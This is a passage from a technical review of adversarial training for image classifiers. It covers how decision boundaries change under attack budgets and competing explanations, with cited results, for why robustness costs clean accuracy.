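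Bungert and colleagues proved in general that two operations on a classifier's decision regions never raise its adversarial risk. Closing reassigns to class 1 every part of the class 0 region that is too thin to hold a ball of radius ε, and opening trims the class 1 region in the same way. Under the 0-1 loss, then, a pocket too small to hold such a ball never lowers the adversarial risk. A larger pocket can remain without raising the risk if the neighbours are far enough away, as they are for a traffic sign planted among animal photographs.

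### Smooth solutions

Bungert and colleagues used the same operations to show that, with ordinary straight-line distance, for every positive budget at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. Here, smooth means that the boundary has a tangent everywhere, and that between two nearby boundary points a distance d apart, the tangent's direction changes by at most a constant times the cube root of d. The result covers finite training sets and data for which the best classifier without an attacker has a jagged boundary.

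Many other optimal classifiers may exist, and some of them are jagged, because any region between the opened and closed versions of an optimal region is also optimal, whatever the shape of its edge. The theorem guarantees that a smooth optimal classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Even a smooth boundary cannot always bend gently enough for a ball of radius ε to touch it at every point from either side. In one of the paper's examples, the largest ball that can do so has a radius of about 0.41ε.

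### How the boundary moves as the budget grows

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, asked how the best boundary shifts as an attacker grows stronger. They started from the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely class at every input and has the lowest possible clean risk. Suppose that inputs lie on a line, with class 1 to the left of a boundary b and class 0 to the right, and let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the share of data in that class. The Bayes boundary is where f₁(b) = f₀(b). With an attacker, the condition becomes

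f₁(b − ε) = f₀(b + ε)

Moving the boundary slightly to the right puts the class 1 points at b − ε out of the attacker's reach and brings the class 0 points at b + ε within it. At the best position, the gain from the class 1 points equals the loss from the class 0 points.

For example, suppose that near zero f₁ falls like e⁻²ˣ and f₀ rises like eˣ. The Bayes boundary is at 0. Under attack, the boundary b satisfies −2(b − ε) = b + ε, so b = ε/3, and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3 moves the boundary 0.1 to the right. The total density f₁ + f₀ falls in that direction, so the boundary moves to where there are fewer data. If the two densities were mirror images, it would stay at 0.

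In more than one dimension, how fast each point of the boundary moves for small ε depends on the curvature of the boundary as well as the slope of the data density. The boundary moves more slowly where the balance between the classes changes abruptly, because a small shift there misclassifies many inputs.

This motion is a form of mean curvature flow, which is the most efficient way of shortening a boundary. Every point of the surface moves towards the inside of the bend at a speed equal to the surface's curvature there. In the plane, with evenly spread data, a circle of radius r shrinks at speed 1/r, so a circle of radius 1 disappears after 0.5 units of time and one of radius 0.1 after 0.005. The flow therefore removes small bumps and islands first, while long, gentle curves hardly move.

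García Trillos and Murray's result in higher dimensions applied to small budgets and assumed that the moving boundary stayed smooth. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, gave a rigorous proof over longer times, but for a modified procedure that repeats adversarial training many times with a tiny budget:

1. Start with the Bayes classifier.
2. Find a new region that minimises the perimeter term plus a charge for every input whose predicted class has changed. The charge is the input's distance from the previous boundary, divided by ε.
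3. Repeat step 2, so that after k rounds the attacker has used a total budget of kε.

As ε goes to zero, the sequence of boundaries converges to mean curvature flow with an additional drift towards regions where data is sparser. Without the distance penalty, a smooth boundary would not move between rounds when ε is small. The proof applies up to the first singularity, for example when an island vanishes or a region pinches in two.

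These theorems apply to two-class problems and to classifiers whose decision boundaries can take any shape. A neural network can represent only some shapes, and gradient descent can reach only some of those. The flow result also assumes that the perturbation budget shrinks to zero and that the data density is smooth and positive throughout the domain. In practice, photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and developers train on a finite number of them with a fixed budget. The theory gives good reason to expect shorter, smoother boundaries near the data, but only measurements can show whether trained networks have them.

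### Early measurements: a flatter loss

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provided early evidence that extra training on adversarial examples, which flattened the loss, also changed the decision boundary. They drew slices of the input space around individual images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One axis of each slice pointed straight at the boundary and the other pointed in a random direction. After the extra training, the boundary was further from the image and visibly flatter.

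At 100 random test images, they measured how strongly the loss curved in each of the 3,072 directions of the input space. A few directions accounted for most of the curvature. The extra training also aligned the direction of greatest curvature more closely with the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Curvature along the gradient changes how quickly the loss rises, but it does not bend the surfaces on which the loss is constant. The alignment is therefore further indirect evidence of a flatter boundary.

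### Measuring the boundary itself

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary directly. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The main comparison was between two copies of a ResNet-50, a common image network, one trained in the ordinary way and the other adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each image they proceeded as follows:

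1. Search for the shortest change, in ℓ2 distance, that makes the network predict another class.
2. Search for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until there are 50.
3. Pick 100 random directions within the space that these changes span, and find the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval.

The table shows how many images out of 100 each network still classified correctly after a change of the stated length. Multiplying these counts by the network's clean accuracy (95.25% for the ordinary network and 90.83% for the adversarially trained one) gives the published accuracies.

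| Length of change (ℓ2) | Ordinary, nearest direction | Adversarial, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

In the ordinary network, 98 images lay within 0.25 of the decision boundary. In the adversarially trained network, only 12 did, and the median distance was between 0.5 and 1. The true distances may be somewhat shorter because the search for the nearest boundary point is approximate.

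Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images, but it was still close in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, a change of length 2 was enough to make the adversarially trained network misclassify 81 of the 100 images. Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. It usually varied little between directions, and even less in the adversarially trained network. These comparisons leave out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values. The findings are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are rare, isolated points or sit on sharp spikes of the boundary.

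Two versions of a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, showed the same contrast, and the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. On handwritten digits, a change of length 2 in the direction where the boundary was nearest reduced accuracy to 1.8% for the ordinary network and 69.0% for the adversarially trained one.

The researchers measured the boundary's curvature using 50 of the images and ten directions for each. They computed the principal curvatures, which describe how sharply the boundary bends in each direction; a flat surface has curvature 0 and a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r. Adversarial training flattened the boundary both between a test image and its adversarial examples and between one test image and another. The flattening was stronger close to the images. This fits the perimeter result, in which the penalty on a boundary depends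 on how much data lies near it, although the network had ten classes and a fixed budget. The two networks differed less when the researchers measured curvature in random directions than in the directions where the boundary was closest.

These measurements also correct earlier work on the curvature of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two class scores are equal. This curvature differs from that of the scores or the loss. Paiton and colleagues tested published formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every principal curvature should be 1, but a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis was off by about 150 on average. An earlier formula by another group was off by 0.1, and the new one was correct to 15 decimal places. The older formulas may still have been adequate for their original uses.

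### Which classes lie next to an image

Crossing the boundary around an image can lead to several classes, depending on the direction. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class across the boundary in each of the 50 directions and summarised the spread as an entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and rises as the directions divide more evenly among classes. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships.

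They conclude that the neighbours of an image become more varied and less related to it in meaning. The evidence for this is weaker than for distance and flatness. In the larger network, the entropy rose for only six classes. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the larger network. Each of these figures is based on ten images.

### Excessive margin

The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, measured either overall or along a chosen direction. A classifier that is robust at budget ε needs a margin of at least ε in every direction. A larger margin has no benefit under the 0-1 loss, and it can cause errors because everything between the input and the boundary receives the input's label. Suppose ε is 0.5 and, in one direction from a photograph of a cat, real photographs of dogs begin at a distance of 1.2. A boundary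 at 0.6 leaves both the cat and the dogs a margin of at least 0.6 in that direction, whereas a boundary at 1.5 mislabels the dogs between 1.2 and 1.5 as cats.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary too far along certain adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy. Their helper-based adversarial training adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data to limit the growth of the margin. It improved clean accuracy noticeably without reducing robustness, which suggests that the extra margin was unnecessary.

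Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, combined helper examples with methods that prevent robust accuracy from falling late in training. Those methods tend to reduce clean accuracy further, and the helper examples recovered some of that loss, again without reducing robustness.

The loss function is a likely cause of the excess. The perimeter term is zero once the boundary is at least ε from all the data, so minimising it does not move the boundary any further. But networks are trained with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as confidence in the right label rises, even when every point in the ball is already classified correctly. Training can therefore continue to push the boundary outwards.

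Adversarial training can produce uneven margins. Paiton and colleagues measured the margins of 100 images in a network trained with a budget of 0.5. The margin was below 0.5 for 28 images and above 1 for 40. Whether a margin is excessive depends on the image as well as the margin's length. In one of their examples, a ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

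### Boundaries that stay too close

Adversarial training lowers the loss at attacked points, which moves the decision boundary but does not set margins directly. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) pointed out that it was therefore unclear whether training increases the margin of every vulnerable point. They developed a way to measure how fast the boundary moves relative to each point.

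Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how far an attack changed the logits (raw class scores) of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The logits changed less for images whose predictions the attack flipped than for those it failed to flip. They concluded that the network's response to the flipped images is already stable enough and that the decision boundary lies too close to them, whereas the usual explanation is that the network has not yet learned to respond to them consistently.

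The comparison has two weaknesses. First, an image near the boundary can flip after only a small change in its logits, so the flipped images will tend to include many with small changes. Second, Wang and Liu tested the adversarially trained network with PGD but ordinary networks with random perturbations. They found the opposite pattern in the ordinary networks, where flipped images had the larger changes, but the attack as well as the training could account for the difference.

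They also describe a widespread view that adversarial training makes boundaries more complicated, which seems to contradict the findings that it makes them flatter. The two can be compatible, because a boundary can be flat near each image and still wind between images. In a picture reproduced by Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, for example, a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through several of the ℓ∞ balls around them, and the robust boundary has to bend to avoid those balls. The robust boundary has a more complicated shape than the straight line but a smaller data-weighted perimeter.

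Wang and Liu's own method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), tries to improve the boundary's position by making the logits change steadily on the way from a clean image to its adversarial version. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · ‖ (z(x̃) − z(x))/α − (z(x′) − z(x̃))/(1 − α) ‖²

Here z gives the logits, x′ is the adversarial image, x̃ lies a fraction α of the way from x to x′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With α = ½, the usual setting, a logit that falls from 6 at x to 2 at x′ should be 4 at x̃. Standard adversarial training instead pushes the logits at x and x′ to be the same. Wang and Liu argue that this gives the network no useful signal about where the boundary should go.

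For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, adding the penalty to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.2% and robust accuracy, measured against AutoAttack, from 46.7% to 48.0%. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 79.7% to 80.0% but lowered robust accuracy from 47.6% to 47.5%. On CIFAR-100, adding it to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 56.6% to 58.2% and barely changed robust accuracy. Steadier logits therefore help a little in most of these tests, but accuracy alone is not enough evidence to confirm that the boundary moved to a better place.

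## Why clean accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows

Training against larger perturbations usually lowers clean accuracy more. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. At 8/255, leaving half of each training batch unperturbed raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

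Researchers disagree about why clean accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. Accurate prediction may depend on patterns that an attacker can erase, or the dataset may be too small to train a robust model. The network may be too simple or the training method unsuitable. Some perturbations may also be large enough to change what the image shows. Several of these causes can operate at once, but more data or better training would remove the drop in accuracy from only some of them.

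### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the loss is unavoidable in one artificial task. Each example has a label y and d + 1 features:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. One that uses a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

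An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that averages the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't change the sign of x₁, because that would require moving it by more than 1.

No other classifier can avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, at this budget or a larger one, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

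robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack. This is because x₁ and the weak features sometimes point to different labels, and the classifier can't tell whether an attack caused the conflict. They conflict in the 5% of clean examples where x₁ is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak features there, but under attack they conflict in the 95% of examples where x₁ is right, so it should follow x₁. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most 1% of examples, which is a fifth of the clean conflicts. It can therefore follow x₁ in at most a fifth of conflicts, so under attack it gets at most a fifth of 95% right, or 19%.

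If clean accuracy drops to 96%, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only x₁ reaches both. The bound applies to every classifier, however complex, and to any amount of training data.

The same reasoning suggests why the loss grows gradually. A linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack gains from a feature only if the feature's correlation with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|, is at least about ε. Raising the budget ε leaves more features below that threshold. Tsipras and colleagues saw such a threshold in linear classifiers trained to separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

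Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs contain many such features. They define a feature f as any function from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average E[y·f(x)] is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the artificial task, an attack lowers a weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, but lowers that of x₁ only from 0.90 to 0.84.

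To test whether non-robust features help on real images, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 image and choose a target class at random.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network predict the target class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class, even though a person still sees the original object.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on the original, unperturbed test set.

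The new network got 63.3% of the test images right, against 95.3% for one trained on the normal data and 10% for guessing. In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong label, yet the network scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs. Adversarial training teaches a network not to use these patterns, which should reduce its clean accuracy.

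Ilyas and colleagues also calculated how this happens for two normally distributed classes and an ℓ2 attacker. The best ordinary classifier weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance s. For small budgets, adversarial training keeps the mean but replaces s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. Take two features that both have mean 0.2y, one with variance 0.01 and the other with variance 1. The first is much more precise, and the ordinary classifier gives it 100 times the weight of the second. Once 1/λ reaches 0.1, the ratio is only 8.7, and clean accuracy has dropped from 97.8% to 92.8%.

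### Objections to the fragile-feature account

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features carry real information about the images. They built datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them with and without labels. They divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labels but 0.074 with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of one image. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.775.

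Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This weakens the claim that they are as meaningful as visible features, but it barely affects the explanation for lost accuracy, because the classifiers that lose accuracy are trained with labels, and a shortcut that works on the test set raises test accuracy even if it isn't meaningful.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights. Repairing a blind spot doesn't necessarily remove useful information, so adversarial examples alone don't show that robustness must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task in which ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on fragile features, but adversarial training produces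 one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

The most common objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, since they classify an image equally well after a perturbation too small to notice. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may still depend on such patterns and lose accuracy without them.

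### Too little training data

A robust model may exist but be hard to learn from few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes with normally distributed inputs centred on θ and −θ. Each input has d values, θ has length √d, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of up to about d^¼. They proved that a single labelled example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy. For a budget ε above a small threshold, about ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, and no learning method can do well with far fewer. Doubling the budget therefore takes roughly four times as much data.

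For example, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, with d = 10,000 and σ = 5. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as its weights w. With one training example, each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. A new input's signed score has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right on clean data. But an attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise makes ‖w‖₁ about 40,700. At ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about 20,300, which flips nearly every prediction. With 100 training examples, the noise in each weight is ten times smaller and ‖w‖₁ is about 10,100. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and nearly every prediction stays correct.

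This explains poor robust accuracy better than the loss of clean accuracy, because the learner in the example has excellent clean accuracy from the start. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how limited data can also reduce clean accuracy. In their linear regression model, a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists and every training label is correct, yet adding perturbed examples can raise the clean error.

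Their example has three features. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), so the data determine only the third weight. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to zero. If the true values of those two weights are 1 and 0, and the first two features are uncorrelated with population mean squares of 1 and 10, the clean error is 1² × 1 + 0² × 10 = 1.

Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are ½ and ½. The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong. Because the second feature varies more across the population, the clean error rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. In general, if the true weights are θ₁ and θ₂ and the mean squares are λ₁ and λ₂, the extra example raises the error when

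λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

The harm arises because the learner is biased towards small weights regardless of how much each feature varies. The extra example could not raise the error if the two features varied equally, or if the augmented data covered every direction and so determined all the weights. The same problem occurs when fitting a staircase-shaped curve. With few points, an ordinary learner fits a straight line close to all the steps, while a learner that also fits small perturbations of each point reproduces the flat steps near the data and makes large errors elsewhere.

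An adversarially trained network can fit CIFAR-10's training images closely but generalise poorly to new ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a network with clean accuracy of 99.8% on the training set and 83.5% on the test set. Its robust accuracy was 93.5% on the training set and 43.5% on the test set. An ordinary network had clean accuracy of 100% on the training set and 93.8% on the test set.

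### Why unlabelled data helps

In the regression example, the learner needs to know which features vary most, and it can find out from inputs without labels. Robust self-training uses such inputs in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets, using clean and perturbed copies.

The robust model now has to match the ordinary one's predictions on typical inputs, so changing the weight of a highly variable feature incurs a large penalty. In the example, the first two weights must still add up to 1, but this rule sets them to 10/11 and 1/11, which reduces the clean error from the original 1 to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model it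 starts from. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that robust self-training removes most of the loss of clean accuracy in a version of the staircase problem.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training, a method called robust self-training. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% for standard adversarial training and from 84.0% to 89.7% for TRADES, while robust accuracy rose by 12.7 and 7.7 percentage points. An ordinary network reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so the extra images recovered slightly more than half of the loss. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary network also trained with the unlabelled images, which reached 96.4%, 4.6 points above the best robust model. For small budgets, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training at every labelled sample size they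 tried.

### Too little capacity

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposes that robust classification may need a more complex classifier than ordinary classification. In one of its examples, each of n inputs equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. With n = 100,000, the inputs sum to about 2,000y with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the sum almost always matches y. An attacker who may change each input by ½ can shift the sum by 50,000, enough to reverse its sign.

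Every linear classifier is vulnerable at this budget, but a classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely, because an input of +1 can fall only to 0.5. Nakkiran also proved that linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1 face a trade-off, because using more inputs makes them more accurate on clean data but gives the attacker more to change. Schmidt and colleagues found that, on data of this kind, a linear classifier needs many more examples to become robust, while one that rounds its inputs does not. Adding a rounding layer to a network for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1.

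The required complexity can be far greater. In Nakkiran's second example, the label is the output of a function that no fast program can predict better than chance. One extra input also encodes the label, but its signal is no larger than ε. An ordinary classifier reads that input and makes no mistakes. An attacker can erase that signal, so a robust classifier has to compute the function, which takes exponential time.

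Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks have enough capacity to fit even random labels. Yang and colleagues' results support this, because their network fit most attacked training images. However, memorising a training set may take less capacity than being robust on new images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that both network size and data matter. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. With good synthetic images, making the best use of ten times as much computation meant training a network about 3.6 times as large on about 2.7 times as many images.

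### Unsuitable training

A large enough network with enough data could still lose accuracy if adversarial training handles some images badly, for example by imposing excessive margins. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, using CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing or removing the perturbations on these images changed clean accuracy but had almost no effect on robust accuracy, while reducing them on the other images made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial training therefore loses some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return.

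Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, suggest that adversarial training may also change more parameters than it needs to. In an adversarially trained image transformer, the top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient magnitude. Updating only a small share of the parameters gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them. But setting the top 5% to zero cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8% and robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%. Clean and robust accuracy evidently depend on many of the same parameters, so the method does not cleanly separate them.

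### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues challenged the idea that the data make the loss unavoidable. If every pair of examples from different classes is more than 2ε apart, their perturbation balls don't overlap, and a classifier can give each ball a single label. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

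| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four datasets.

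"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that a classifier that is both accurate and robust to perturbations of size up to r exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An example from class A is at distance 0 from class A and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by up to r changes each distance by at most r, so class A remains at least as close as any other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27 levels out of 255, which is more than three times the usual budget.

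The result counts against applying the Tsipras bound directly to image datasets, because the classes in that artificial task overlap. It also makes it harder to argue that clean accuracy falls because no classifier can be both accurate and robust, and Yang and colleagues built small networks to show that both are achievable on some of the datasets. They attribute the loss to current training methods, which generalise poorly. As evidence, they report that adding dropout to TRADES training on house numbers, with β = 3, raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

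Their argument leaves two gaps. The first is between a finite dataset and the population it comes from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires the whole classes to be separated, but they could measure separation only between images in the datasets. The difference is large in high dimensions. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples from the Tsipras task with 10,000 weak features. The ℓ∞ distance between two examples is the largest difference in any one feature, and with so many noisy features it almost certainly exceeds 4 for every pair from opposite classes. The attacker's budget is only 0.06, so the dataset would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier for the task can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust. Separation within a dataset therefore cannot rule out fragile features as the cause.

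The second gap is that a robust classifier may exist without being learnable from a training set. The classifier in the proof depends on the exact location of every class, but a training set contains only scattered points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formalises this in a "No Free Robustness" theorem. The theorem describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but these two facts do not guarantee that any algorithm can learn a robust classifier from the data.

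### Perturbations that change the true label

All these accounts assume that a perturbed image keeps its original label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that large budgets can break this assumption. For an image x, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable example of another class. A classifier that is robust beyond ε*(x) must give the original label to an image that now belongs to a different class.

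In one study, researchers altered handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most ε, and asked people to label the results. At ε = 0.3, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 21% of the images made automatically and 26% of those made by hand. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The researchers then tested a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. On the digits altered within that limit, the model agreed with people on only 60% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones, because it kept the original label, as guaranteed, for many images in which people no longer saw the original digit.

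No fixed budget can suit every image. A small change in pixel values can change an image's class, while a much larger one, such as a different background, may not. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, at the standard budget of 8/255, about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs no longer fit their original labels. To get this figure, they attacked their best network, which had a robust accuracy of 74%, and showed people the images that fooled it. People would therefore score about 90% on the attacked images, which is roughly the limit the researchers predict for networks with unlimited data and computation. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations,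 or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips.

The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but the human study was small and the prediction extrapolates far beyond 74%. The choice of network also matters, because perturbations designed to fool a robust network change an image's appearance more than those designed to fool an ordinary one. The class distances measured by Yang and colleagues don't contradict the finding, because they are distances between real images, and an attack can produce an ambiguous image that lies between two real ones and appears in neither class's data.

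Label changes explain a limit on robust accuracy more directly than they explain a loss of clean accuracy. Training on a picture of a 5 labelled "3" could teach a model to misread genuine 5s, but only if the test set contains similar ones. Tsipras and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and it still reached 97.4% clean accuracy, although people gave a different label to about a quarter of the digits altered at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that standard datasets contain "overly robust" features, which predict the labels within the dataset but do not define the classes. A model that relies on these features can score well on the test set while ignoring changes that matter to people.

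### What a non-trivial budget means

Szyller and Asokan wrote that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy for "non-trivial" budgets. Explanations for this differ on how large the budget must be before accuracy falls and on what would reduce the drop.

| Cause | The budget becomes non-trivial when | Effect of much more data | Effect of a much larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | it is large enough to cancel features that the model relies on | loss remains | loss remains |
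| Too little data | it exceeds what the training set supports, about √n/d^¼ in the Gaussian model with n examples | loss disappears | little change |
| Too little capacity | only classifiers beyond the network's reach are robust | loss remains | loss shrinks |
| Unsuitable training | the method gives up accuracy without gaining robustness | depends on the method | depends on the method |
| Changed labels | it exceeds ε*(x) for a noticeable share of images | loss remains | loss remains |

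The effect of more data should best distinguish these accounts, but the results seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when examples are scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but lowers it as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. Both patterns can occur in the same task. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved for a simple model that, under a weak attacker, the drop first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally disappears. Under an attacker strong enough to change the true label, the drop remains even with unlimited data.

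At small budgets, the loss of clean accuracy probably comes from too little data and unsuitable training. Tsipras and colleagues found that a budget of 2/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points, and changing each pixel by at most two brightness levels is very unlikely to turn an image of a cat into one of a dog. The gains from unlabelled images also suggest that much of this loss is avoidable. At 8/255, unlabelled images recovered only part of the loss. The rest could come from fragile features, changed labels or still too little data, and no experiment has yet separated these causes.

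Szyller and Asokan used a perturbation budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10. This is non-trivial in practice because networks lose noticeable accuracy at much smaller budgets, but it is less than half of the 27/255 at which the perturbation balls around the training images would begin to touch. A loss of clean accuracy at this budget therefore does not show that the network had no room to fit isolated labels.

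## How much clean accuracy is lost in practice

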